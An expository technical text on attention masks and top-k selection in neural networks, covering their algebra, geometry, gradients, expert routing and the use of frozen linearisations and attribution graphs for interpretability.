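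Nothing in this argument requires the visible entries of the mask to be 1. Dao and Gu allow any mask that is cheap to multiply by. In Mamba-2, the entry for tokens i and j is the product of the factors a_{j+1} to a_i, each between 0 and 1, so older tokens fade. The running total becomes

y_t = a_t y_{t−1} + x_t

With every factor set to 1/2, the values 1, 2 and 4 give 1, 2.5 and 5.25. Setting every factor to 1 recovers the causal mask. Conversely, if masked attention of this kind can run with a fixed-size memory, its mask must be semiseparable.

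Mamba-2 computes the mask's factors from the input, so the mask is no longer a fixed tensor. The formula for Y is still a contraction of four tensors, but the mask now depends on the text as well as the weights. The published code builds this mask by writing −∞ above the diagonal of a matrix and exponentiating, so the additive form is convenient even in a model without a softmax.

Softmax attention doesn't allow these regroupings, so savings have to come from skipping entries that the mask hides. Wang-Maścianica and Khatri (2026) derive the saving for sliding windows, where each token attends to only a fixed number of recent tokens. The number of blocks to compute then grows in proportion to the text length times the window width, instead of the square of the text length.

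### Position information from the mask

When attention has no mask, shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves, layer by layer, that a whole transformer has this symmetry if it receives no signal about position. Such a model can't learn any task whose expected loss depends on the order of the tokens. The proof assumes that every token applies the same softmax to the whole sequence, which isn't true under a causal mask. Most transformers encode position explicitly. GPT-2, for example, adds a separate vector for each position to the token embeddings.

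*Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) derives the same symmetry for a single attention head and notes that causal heads lack it. If a permutation matrix P shuffles the tokens, the scores S become PSPᵀ. The outputs would be shuffled in the same way if the mask C also became PCPᵀ, but the mask is fixed. The symmetry therefore holds only for permutations that leave C unchanged. Each row of the causal mask has a different number of ones, so the identity is the only such permutation.

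A network could use this to work out a token's position. Suppose the first token has the value 1, all later tokens have the value 0, and all scores are equal. The head then averages over the visible tokens and outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, from which later layers can compute the position. If all the tokens are identical, the average is the same at every position, and later layers cannot compute the position from it.

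One layer also gives only limited information about order. In "dog bites man today" and "man bites dog today", the last word attends to the same set of words, so without positional signals the first layer gives it the same output in both. The outputs at "dog" and "man" differ, because each depends on which words came before. A second layer can pass that difference to "today".

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causal language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and no positional signals, and could recover each token's approximate position from the models' internal activations. Models trained to fill in missing words, which see text on both sides, did not learn positions. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that causal attention is the reason. Their comparison doesn't isolate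 the mask, because the two kinds of model also had different training tasks. But the symmetry argument supports the conjecture, since an architecture with neither a mask nor a positional signal can't produce outputs that depend on position, whatever its training task.

The mask doesn't fully replace positional signals, at least at these sizes. The models without positional signals always predicted text very slightly worse than the others.

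By hiding later tokens, the causal mask can also block a transfer of information that a task needs. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) shows this for a task in which a model receives a permutation and a permuted sequence and has to restore the original order. Without the mask, two attention layers are enough, and in experiments accuracy rose from chance to nearly perfect.

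### Gradients at masked entries

Let A_ij be the weight that token i gives to token j, and S_ij the corresponding score. The derivative of A_ij is A_ij(1 − A_ij) with respect to S_ij and −A_ij A_ik with respect to any other score S_ik in the same row. A hidden token has a weight of 0, so every derivative with respect to its score is 0. In the second row of the three-token example, where the weights are 0.25, 0.75 and 0, raising the first score changes the weights at rates of 0.1875, −0.1875 and 0, while raising the third score changes none of them.

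The zero derivative for a hidden score is correct for changes of any size, unlike the one in the previous section's small ReLU network, because the output doesn't depend on the hidden score at all. The zero also doesn't stop the network from learning, because W_Q and W_K are the same at every position and receive gradients from all the visible pairs. A visible score can have a zero derivative too. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 whatever its score, and the derivative is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

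Under the mask, a token's key and value affect only the outputs for that token and later ones, so their gradients in linear attention are running totals, summed backwards from the end of the text. Katharopoulos and colleagues use this to save memory. Standard software would store H for every token until the backward pass, which would multiply memory use by about 64 for the head described above. Their method recomputes H in a forward sweep for the queries' gradients, then makes one backward sweep for the keys and values, so it keeps only one such matrix at a time.

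A row in which every entry is hidden has no correct gradient. Its exponentials and their sum are all 0, so its attention weights are 0/0. The causal mask alone never produces such a row, since each token can attend to itself. But programmers often combine it with a second mask that hides padding, the filler tokens that bring texts in a batch to the same length. If the padding comes first, the first filler token has nothing to attend to. In floating-point arithmetic, 0/0 gives the value NaN ("not a number"), and any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN. One such row can therefore turn the gradient of every parameter it shares with the rest of the batch into NaN, even if the network never uses the row's output.

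A finite mask avoids NaN but can give a wrong answer without any warning. Taylor's induction-head code masks the diagonal as well as the later tokens, so every score in the first token's row is masked. The code subtracts 100,000 from all of them, which has no effect because softmax doesn't change when the same number is subtracted from a whole row. The code also sets the later tokens' scores to 0 but keeps the first token's own score, which averages about 192. The first token therefore gives practically all its attention to itself, which the mask was supposed to prevent.

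Wang-Maścianica and Khatri instead assign a default output, such as the zero vector, to every empty row. The output is then constant, so its gradient is zero. This is a separate convention, since the masked softmax formula gives no value for an empty row.

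## What kind of function top-k selection is

A causal mask is fixed before the network sees any text. Top-k also multiplies entries by ones and zeros, but it chooses them by comparing the entries themselves, so its mask changes with the input. The name "top-k" covers three different functions of a vector x:

- the selection mask m(x), which has a 1 for each of the k largest entries and a 0 for every other entry
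- the kept values m(x)∘x, which are x with all but its k largest entries set to zero
- the sum of the k largest entries, which is a single number

For x = (3.0, 2.0, 1.9, 0.5) and k = 2, the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0), the kept values are (3.0, 2.0, 0, 0) and their sum is 5.0. Raising the third entry by 0.2 lifts it above the second, so the mask becomes (1, 0, 1, 0) and the kept values become (3.0, 0, 2.1, 0). The kept values move a distance of √(2.0² + 2.1²) = 2.9, but their sum rises only to 5.1.

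The mask is piecewise constant, because it doesn't change at all until one entry overtakes another. The kept values are piecewise linear, but they jump when the selection changes, however small the change in x. Raising the third entry from 1.999 to 2.001 still moves them by 2.83. The sum never jumps. It is the largest of the six sums of two entries, which are 5.0, 4.9, 3.5, 3.9, 2.5 and 2.4, and the maximum of several linear functions is always continuous and convex. (A function is convex if its value halfway between two inputs is never more than the average of its values at those inputs.)

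Adding the same constant to every score does not change the selection. In *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also require this property of smooth substitutes for top-k. Adding 1 to every entry of x leaves the mask unchanged, but the kept values become (4.0, 3.0, 0, 0) and their sum becomes 7.0.

### The mask as a gradient and as an optimum

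Close to x, the two largest entries remain the first and second, so the sum of the k largest is x₁ + x₂. Its gradient is therefore (1, 1, 0, 0), which is the mask. The sum rises by 0.1 in the example because its slope with respect to the third entry is 0 while that entry increases from 1.9 to 2.0, and 1 from 2.0 to 2.1.

The mask's own derivative is zero wherever it exists, which makes training through top-k difficult, as a later section explains.

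The mask also solves a linear programme, which is the problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints:

maximise Σ m_i x_i, subject to 0 ≤ m_i ≤ 1 and Σ m_i = k

The m_i need not be whole numbers. For example, the vector (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) is allowed, but it gives 3.0 + 1.0 + 0.95 = 4.95, less than the mask's 5.0. Moving weight from a smaller entry to a larger one never lowers the total, so one can keep moving it until the k largest entries have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. The maximum is therefore the sum of the k largest entries.

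The allowed vectors form a solid called a hypersimplex, whose corners are the possible masks. For n = 4 and k = 2, it is an octahedron with six corners. As x varies, the optimum stays at one corner and then jumps to another. The outputs of smooth versions of top-k, covered in a later section, instead move through the points between the corners.

### Why no finite tensor represents top-k

Finite tensor diagrams that may use several copies of x compute exactly the polynomials in x. Polynomials are continuous, so these diagrams can't compute the mask or the kept values, which are discontinuous. The sum of the kept values is continuous, but it isn't a polynomial either. It stays at 5.0 while the third entry of x rises from 0.5 to 2.0, and increases after that. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, which also excludes ReLU.

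The jumps also prevent polynomials from approximating top-k selection as closely as they approximate ReLU, because polynomials are continuous. When the second and third entries are both close to 2.0, the kept values are close to either (3.0, 2.0, 0, 0) or (3.0, 0, 2.0, 0), which are 2.83 apart. Any continuous function has nearly the same value on both sides of the tie, so its largest error near the tie is at least half that distance, or 1.41.

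One can still write the kept values as a matrix times x:

D(x) x, where D(x) has the mask on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere

In the example, D(x) has the diagonal (1, 1, 0, 0). If the mask m didn't depend on x, applying it would be an ordinary contraction of m and x with a copy tensor, as with the multiplicative causal mask. But D depends on x, so the product isn't linear in x and can't be computed separately for each path and then summed. Suppose two paths contribute (3, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0.9, 0.5), which add up to x. Applying top-2 to each path separately keeps both the 1 and the 0.9, so the third entry of the sum is 1.9. Applying top-2 to x sets that entry to 0.

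### Competition between entries

Unlike most other ways of zeroing entries, top-k keeps or zeroes each entry depending on all the others. The table shows the results of several operations on x before and after its third entry rises from 1.9 to 2.1.

| Operation | Before | After | Can raising one entry remove another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU after subtracting 1.95 | (1.05, 0.05, 0, 0) | (1.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0) | No |
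| Fixed threshold at 1.95 | (3.0, 2.0, 0, 0) | (3.0, 2.0, 2.1, 0) | No |
| Top-2, kept values | (3.0, 2.0, 0, 0) | (3.0, 0, 2.1, 0) | Yes |
| Argmax, as a mask | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Yes |
| Sorting | (3.0, 2.0, 1.9, 0.5) | (3.0, 2.1, 2.0, 0.5) | No, it keeps every entry |

A fixed threshold agrees with top-2 on the original x, but after x changes, the threshold keeps three entries, while top-2 removes a 2.0 that has not changed. Argmax, which picks out the largest entry, is the selection mask for k = 1. Sorting compares all the entries but removes none, and its output moves by only 0.14. Sorting also gives more information than selection needs. Four distinct numbers have 24 possible orders, but top-2 ignores the order within the selected pair and within the rejected pair, so it distinguishes only 24 / 4 = 6 cases.

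*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives ReLU, the fixed threshold and top-k from the same problem, which is to find a vector with no negative entries that is close to the input, while penalising or limiting its nonzero entries. A penalty proportional to each entry's size gives ReLU applied after subtracting a constant. A fixed penalty for each nonzero entry gives a fixed threshold, and a limit of k nonzero entries gives top-k. With either penalty, each entry can be decided separately, but under the limit, whether an entry is kept depends on the others. In this definition top-k also sets negative entries to zero when they are among the k largest, though this rarely matters in a sparse autoencoder, where k is much smaller than the number of latents.

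Top-k can also be thought of as applying a threshold computed from the scores. *Fast LapSum* (Antczak, Książek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as cutting the scores at a quantile. The threshold is the k-th largest score, which equals the sum of the k largest minus the sum of the k − 1 largest, or 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0 in the example. Both sums are continuous in the scores, so the threshold is too. The kept values can still jump, because an entry that falls below the threshold changes from the threshold value to zero. ReLU has no such jump because its threshold is zero.

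### Regions and ties

With n = 4 and k = 2, the first two entries are the largest when x₁ > x₃, x₁ > x₄, x₂ > x₃ and x₂ > x₄. These four inequalities define a region on which the mask is constant and the kept values are linear functions of the input. There are six such regions, one for each pair of entries. In general there are n choose k regions, each defined by k(n − k) inequalities. Each region is a convex cone, meaning that it contains the sum of any two of its vectors and any positive multiple of one.

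The set of inputs for which a particular entry survives need not be convex. With k = 2, the first entry survives in (1, 3, 0, 0) and in (1, 0, 3, 0), but not in the vector halfway between them, (1, 1.5, 1.5, 0). *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) proves the corresponding result for expert layers. Each expert receives inputs from a convex cone if the router picks one expert per token, but from a union of cones if it picks several. The paper therefore cautions that an expert may not occupy a direction in the input space when k > 1.

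Neighbouring regions meet where the k-th and (k+1)-th largest entries are equal. Ties among the selected entries, or among the rejected ones, have no effect. For (3.0, 2.0, 2.0, 0.5) the sum is still 5.0, but the masks (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) both give this sum, as does every weighted average of them, such as (1, 0.7, 0.3, 0). The solutions of the linear programme therefore form an edge, and the sum has a corner at this point, so it has no single gradient there.

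An implementation needs a rule for choosing between the tied entries. *AbsTopK* suggests taking the entries with the smallest indices, and *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026), a statistical study of expert layers, assumes a fixed order of priority among the experts. Either rule breaks the symmetry under reordering, because swapping the two tied entries leaves the input and therefore the output unchanged, while symmetry requires the corresponding output entries to swap. Keeping every entry that reaches the threshold would preserve the symmetry, but it would keep three entries instead of two.

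Exact ties have probability zero for inputs drawn from a continuous distribution, but inputs can still fall close to a tie. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measure how much space these inputs occupy in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. Within a ball of radius R, the share of the volume within a distance ε of a two-way tie is proportional to ε/R, while for a three-way tie it is proportional to (ε/R)². When ε is small compared with R, almost all the volume near ties is therefore near two-way ties only.

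The paper also proves that an input moving at random leaves its region through a pairwise tie with probability one, and gives a lower bound on the chance that it leaves within a given time. In the example, x is 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.07 away from the nearest tie. If x moves until each entry's displacement has a standard deviation of 0.1, the selection has at least a 48% chance of changing along the way, according to the bound. Tran Huu and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate or structured perturbations may behave differently.

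In an expert layer, the size of the jump depends on the experts as well as the scores. With the top two scores at 3.0 and 2.0, softmax over the selected experts gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a third expert also reaches 2.0 and displaces the second, it takes the 0.27 weight, so the output jumps by 0.27 times the difference between the second and third experts' outputs. Tran Huu and colleagues moved an input across a boundary in a trained image classifier with 32 experts per layer, four of them active. The difference in output persisted as the step across the boundary shrank towards zero. They chose an input for which this difference was large, so the experiment confirms that the jumps exist but doesn't show their typical size.

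A small change to the router's weights, like a small change to the input, can change which experts are selected and make the output jump. The usual way to bound how many examples a model needs relies on similar weights giving similar outputs. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) shows that for expert layers with top-k routing, the bound needs an extra term, which reflects how many different patterns of selection the router can produce on the training examples.

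### Piecewise-linear geometry

A sparse autoencoder that uses top-k first computes a score w_i·x + b_i for each latent, so its regions in the input space depend on the encoder's weights. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, identify their exact shape. On the region where a set S of latents wins, the whole autoencoder is one affine function (a linear function plus a constant):

W_dec P_S (W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

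P_S is the diagonal matrix D from above, with ones for the latents in S. The regions are the cells of a k-th order power diagram. A Voronoi diagram assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. A power diagram first subtracts a fixed weight from each squared distance, and the k-th order version groups points by their k nearest centres.

The proof is short. Take w_i as the centre for latent i, with weight α_i = 2b_i + ‖w_i‖². Then

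‖x − w_i‖² − α_i = ‖x‖² − 2(w_i·x + b_i)

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, so the k highest scores belong to the k nearest centres. Conversely, any k-th order power diagram gives the encoder weights of a top-k autoencoder with those regions, so in principle one could design the regions first and then derive the weights from them.

In two dimensions, take four latents with zero biases and encoder vectors (1, √3), (1, −√3), (0, 0) and (−2, 0), and let k = 2. The six regions are equal wedges around the origin. They are also the cells of an ordinary Voronoi diagram whose centres are the averages of the pairs of encoder vectors, which form the corners of a regular hexagon. Budd and colleagues claim that no four vectors in the plane have pairwise averages at these corners, and use the hexagon to argue that some power diagrams can't come from top-k. The vectors above disprove their example,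 but their conclusion is still correct. When the input is a single number, top-2 selection from four latents can produce at most four of the six possible pairs, so it can't divide a line into six intervals.

Budd and colleagues also compare the top-k autoencoder with the most accurate piecewise affine autoencoder. The latter would choose new directions in every region by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the data there. A top-k autoencoder has to use one dictionary everywhere, so it reconstructs less accurately, but a latent refers to the same direction in every region. This agreed with a small test on 100 points in three clusters, where the autoencoder's error was lower than that of replacing each point with its cluster's average and higher than that of using a separate principal direction for each cluster.

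The theorem makes each region easy to describe, but there can still be far too many regions to check one by one. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents and k = 320, one of the sizes that Budd and colleagues trained, has about 10⁴⁸⁶ possible selections. To prove that two such autoencoders compute the same function, one would have to show that their affine functions agree wherever their regions overlap. Sometimes reordering the latents of one autoencoder is enough to show that it matches the other, but the theorem doesn't provide a general method that avoids the regions. A second selection later in a network would divide every region again.

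### Max-plus algebra

Max-plus algebra, also called tropical algebra, replaces addition with taking the maximum and multiplication with addition. *Tropical Attention* (2025) uses it to build a new form of attention for problems such as dynamic programming. It also describes part of top-k exactly. In ordinary algebra, the sum of all products of two different entries of x is

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ + x₂x₄ + x₃x₄

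Replacing the operations turns this into the maximum of x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃ and so on, which is the sum of the two largest entries. This sum is therefore a polynomial under the new operations, although it is not one in ordinary algebra.

It even has a finite tensor. Let T be a matrix with −∞ on its diagonal and 0 everywhere else. The max-plus version of contracting T with two copies of x is

max over i and j of (T_ij + x_i + x_j)

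For the example this gives 5.0. The −∞ prevents the contraction from using the first entry twice, which would give 6.0. Minus infinity was awkward in the causal mask, but it is an ordinary element of this algebra and acts as its zero. Contractions can also be regrouped as before, since a + max(b, c) = max(a + b, a + c).

Su, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, apply this to expert routing and call their work the first tropical analysis of expert layers. The scores are affine functions of the input, and the boundaries between selections lie where two groups of k experts tie for the highest total score. These boundaries divide the input space into a slice of the example's six regions, or their equivalent for more experts, and each region corresponds to one corner of the hypersimplex. Softmax doesn't move the boundaries, because it preserves the order of the scores.

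The description covers the sum and the boundaries but not the layer's output. Max-plus polynomials are continuous, and so are the differences between them, which earlier work used to describe ReLU networks. An expert layer's output is discontinuous, so it is neither a max-plus polynomial nor a difference of two. Within a region, softmax also gives the experts weights that vary with the input, so the output generally isn't linear there. One can count the regions exactly in max-plus algebra, but still needs ordinary algebra for what the experts compute.

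Su and colleagues use the number of linear regions to argue that routing makes a network more expressive. They compare layers that take five numbers as input and use 20 ReLU units per token. A dense layer of 20 units has at most 21,700 regions. With 16 experts of 20 units each and one active, the maximum is 347,200. With 16 experts of five units each and four active, it is 39,494,000, because there are 1,820 ways to choose four experts from 16.

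The last figure is an upper bound that no such layer can reach, because with only five inputs some sets of four experts can never be selected. By Radon's theorem, a standard result about convex sets, any eight experts include two non-overlapping groups whose scores, averaged with suitable fixed weights, are equal whatever the input values. The smaller group has at most four members, and they can't all outscore every member of the other group. The router therefore can't select a set of four that contains all of the smaller group and none of the other. This obstacle disappears with 15 or more inputs, far fewer than language models have, because the router can then produce any pattern of differences between the 16 scores.

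Even then, the count is the number of regions a layer could have, and is a poor guide to how many a trained layer uses. Su and colleagues describe one way most regions can go unused. If the data lie in a ball far from the origin, they cover only a small range of directions, so routing by direction sends them to few of the possible selections. In six dimensions, doubling an already large distance from the origin reduces the share of directions covered to about 1/32 of its previous value.

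## Freezing the selection to get an exact account of one input

A network that uses top-k can have too many regions to check one by one, but each input lies in only one of them. One can run the network on that input, record which entries it kept, and treat the record as a constant. Recording the attention patterns, gates and normalisation as well leaves only sums of products, so the output has the form A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) combines the weights with the recorded values. Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns of their small models in this way. Their expansion stopped at the first MLP, but freezing the MLP's nonlinear function lets it continue.

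### One head, one layer and a whole model

The output of an attention head at position i is

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

Only the weights A_ij depend nonlinearly on the tokens, and after a run they are fixed numbers. If the second row of the pattern is (0.25, 0.75, 0), as in the causal mask example, the output at the second token is 0.25 W_O W_V x₁ + 0.75 W_O W_V x₂, which is linear in both tokens. The causal mask needs no separate treatment, because its zeros are already in the pattern.

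For a ReLU layer, record a 1 for each positive hidden value and a 0 for each of the others, and put these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix D. Then ReLU(W₁x) = DW₁x, so the output is W₂DW₁x. Take the small network from earlier, where W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2) and W₂ has rows (0, 1) and (2, 0). For x = (2, −1), the hidden values are 1 and −2, so D has the diagonal (1, 0) and

A(x) = W₂DW₁, with rows (0, 0) and (2, 2)

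Multiplying by x gives (0, 2), which is the network's output.

A top-k layer works the same way, with the selection mask on the diagonal of D. Freezing the mask restores the split into paths. In the earlier example, two paths contributed (3, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0.9, 0.5), and applying top-2 to each path separately gave the wrong third entry. Applying the recorded mask (1, 1, 0, 0) to each path gives (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), which sum to the correct result. For an expert layer, one also records the router's weights for the selected experts and freezes the nonlinear function inside each one.

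Smooth activation functions such as GELU and Swish have the form g(z)z, where g(z) is a gate between 0 and 1. For Swish, g is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z). Freezing the function means fixing g(z) at its recorded value and keeping the other z as a variable. Layer normalisation becomes linear once its standard deviation is held constant. Biases add a constant vector, so the frozen network's output has the general form A(x)x + b(x).

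Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, assemble these parts for a whole transformer. Attention mixes positions and the MLP mixes the entries within each vector, so the account needs a tensor with four indices, two for the input's position and entry and two for the output's. Let H and M stand for a layer's frozen attention and MLP, and N₁ and N₂ for the normalisations before them. A layer like those in GPT-2 is then

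(I + M N₂)(I + H N₁)

and the model is the product of its layers. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum over paths that pass through MLPs as well as heads. For 128 tokens in BERT, an older Google model with 768 numbers per token, the whole tensor has about 9.7 billion entries. Atad and colleagues therefore compute only the slice for one output position, which has about 75 million.

One doesn't have to build these matrices by hand, because the software used to train networks can treat chosen values as constants when it computes derivatives. Holding all the gates, patterns and standard deviations constant leaves a linear function whose derivative is A(x).

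*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) did this for Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and several other openly available models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the frozen matrices reproduced the final output vector with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic. A revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as it would if rounding were the only cause. The ordinary derivative, multiplied by the same input, did not reproduce the output.

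Golden then looked for the strongest directions in each token's matrix. A few directions dominated. In the later layers, many of them corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden", the word that two of the models predicted next. In the early layers, the corresponding words made no sense.

### Whether an exact sum is an explanation

The case for treating A(x) as an explanation of the computation rests on four premises:

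1. A(x)x equals the network's output on x.
2. Each term of the sum is therefore what one part of the input, or one path, contributed.
3. These contributions predict how the output would respond if that part changed.
4. The recorded masks, gates and patterns need no explanation of their own, or can get one separately.

The equality holds by construction, so Golden's tiny errors confirm that the code is correct but are little evidence that the account explains anything. Every function, even a lookup table, has a matrix that passes this test. If the output on x is y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² also maps x to y. For the small network above, this matrix has rows (0, 0) and (0.8, −0.4).

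The two matrices give different contributions to the second output, which is 2. In the frozen account, the first input contributes 4 and the second −2. In the other matrix, they contribute 1.6 and 0.4. An account's exactness therefore can't establish what each input contributed, or even whether it raised or lowered the output.

Even if one rejects the second matrix because it ignores the network's weights, freezing still leaves a choice of which values to hold fixed. For the product x₁x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, freezing x₁ gives 2x₂, which attributes the whole output of 6 to x₂, while freezing x₂ attributes all of it to x₁.

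This choice arises in Llama 3 because its MLPs multiply Swish(Wx) by Zx, entry by entry. Golden records Swish(Wx), so all the credit passes through Z. One could instead record Zx and the sigmoid inside Swish, which would send all the credit through W and give the same output. Atad and colleagues acknowledge that they chose some of their linearisations, including the one for activation functions, for simplicity. Freezing an attention pattern is a similar choice, since it credits the token whose value the head copied and not the token whose query matched its key.

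### Frozen coefficients and derivatives

The third premise concerns what happens when the input changes, which the derivative describes for small changes. If f(x) = g(x)x and we freeze g, the coefficient of x is g(x). The derivative of f is g(x) + g′(x)x, so freezing g drops the second term.

| Function | Input | Output | Frozen coefficient | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
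| Swish | −2 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| ReLU | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-2, an entry it keeps | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-2, an entry it removes | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For x², the frozen coefficient is x and the derivative is 2x. Raising the input from 3 to 3.1 raises the output from 9 to 9.61. The derivative gives an estimate of 9.6, while the frozen coefficient gives 9.3. For Swish at −2, the frozen coefficient is positive, but raising the input slightly makes the output more negative.

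For ReLU and top-k, g is constant near the input unless the input lies on a boundary, so g′ is zero and the coefficient equals the derivative. Because g is locally constant, the choice of what to freeze is also much less arbitrary for top-k than for a product of two functions of x. Networks built only from ReLU layers without biases therefore need no freezing, since multiplying their ordinary derivative by the input already gives the output. Golden's method extends earlier work on image-denoising networks of this type.

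Within a region, the frozen account of top-k is correct for changes of any size. In the earlier example, x = (3.0, 2.0, 1.9, 0.5), raising the second entry to 2.5 leaves the selection unchanged, so the frozen account predicts the new output exactly. If the third entry instead rises to 2.1, it displaces the second, and the frozen account fails because it still keeps the second.

Deleting an entry can cause the same failure. With the first entry set to 0, the frozen account predicts (0, 2.0, 0, 0), but top-2 now selects the third entry and gives (0, 2.0, 1.9, 0). A researcher who removes one latent of a top-k autoencoder and runs the selection again may therefore also measure the effect of the latent that replaces it.

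Gates, softmax and normalisation vary continuously, so a language model's frozen account generally holds only at the input itself. Golden says that the matrix will be "extremely different" a short distance away, but that this matters less for language models because they only receive the vectors of actual tokens. However, people often want to know what would happen if a word were different, and replacing a word usually moves the input much further than that.

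Atad and colleagues show that when the input changes by ε, the error is at most the size of the tensor times the size of ε, plus the size of the actual change in the model's output. This bound follows from the triangle inequality and holds for any tensor that reproduces the original output, such as yxᵀ/‖x‖². It doesn't guarantee that the error becomes small close to x, because the output can jump near a tie in a top-k layer.

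How well frozen accounts predict the effects of real changes therefore has to be tested by experiment. Atad and colleagues reduced their tensor to one relevance score per input token, masked up to 30% of the tokens in order of relevance, and measured how far the model's final internal vector moved. Masking by a better ranking should move it further. On an image classifier, DeiT, their best version scored above 0.82, while eight simpler ways of combining attention patterns all scored below 0.6. On film reviews with BERT, it scored 0.158, while the simpler methods scored below 0.09.

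The advantage disappeared on models that predict the next token, where including every component of the model didn't give a better ranking than averaging a few of them. For Pythia-1B, the best frozen score and the best simple average of attention maps were both 3.708. For Phi-1.5, the average did better, at 0.934 to 0.892. Atad and colleagues suggest that such models rely mainly on nearby tokens, which would make the test less informative.

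A second experiment tested whether frozen accounts carry over to new inputs. For relations such as the one between a profession and its usual workplace, Atad and colleagues averaged the frozen tensors of three examples and applied the average to new cases in Pythia-1B. On most of the relations they tried, this matched the model's top prediction more often than an earlier method based on ordinary derivatives did. The comparison is limited because the earlier method, meant mainly for vectors inside the network, had to start from the input embeddings, and because the test included only cases where the right answer was among the model's top 20 predictions. For some relations, such as the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods were close to chance.

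Golden tried a looser form of transfer by applying the matrix from "The Golden Gate" to unrelated prompts. For one prompt, the model wrote about hiking a "Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon. The three pilot examples show that the matrix can carry a concept into other text, but they are too few to show how reliably it does so.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use frozen accounts to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model produce particular outputs. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, and train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLPs. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that its latents read the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

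The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes include the active latents, the input tokens and the output logits. The edge from latent s to latent t has the value

a_s w_st

where a_s is the activation of s. The weight w_st adds up all the frozen paths, through attention heads and residual connections, from the directions that s writes to the direction that t reads. The values of the incoming edges sum exactly to the value of t before its threshold. These fixed thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left.

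The transcoder only approximates the MLPs. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add whatever the transcoder missed as constants, called error nodes, so that every activation and output matches the original. This match is again exact by construction, and the graph leaves the contents of the error nodes unexplained. For one prompt, a disguised request for malware, the error nodes contained nearly everything that led to the model's refusal.

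An exact match doesn't show that the mechanisms are the same, so Ameisen and colleagues changed latents in the original models and compared the effects with the graphs. The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they inhibited the latents for the final digit 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Inhibiting the latents for the final digit 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

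Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test on 20 prompts, removing every latent in turn and measuring the effect on later latents. The ranking of effects predicted by the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured ranking. Another test compared the effects of various changes on the whole frozen model and on the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The disagreement grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, which they suspect is due to the frozen normalisation.

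These tests are weaker evidence about freezing than they look, because the researchers also held the original model's attention patterns fixed while they made the changes. As they point out, this makes the direct effect of one latent on another almost certain to agree with the graph, so the tests mainly show whether the graph predicts indirect effects through other latents. In the case studies, they also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push latents to negative values to change the output noticeably. The tests support the broad structure of the graphs more than the exact edge weights.

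### Explaining the attention pattern

The fourth premise fails when the interesting part of a computation is the choice of where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended there because "Aunt" came before it. Elhage and colleagues had already explained this behaviour in their two-layer models by expanding the attention scores. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless".

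Freezing a selection mask also leaves unexplained why a latent was set to zero. The graphs normally include only active latents, but sometimes what matters is that a latent stayed inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which other latents suppress when the model recognises a name. Explaining why the model made up an answer may require knowing what suppressed them.

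Decomposing the margin between two entries' scores can explain why a single top-k layer selected one over the other. In the example, the second entry scored 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1 higher than the third. One path contributed −1 to this margin and the other contributed 1.1, which put the second entry ahead. The decomposition is exact because each score is a sum of path contributions, even though the mask is not. But it explains only one comparison, and the full selection depends on k(n − k) of them.

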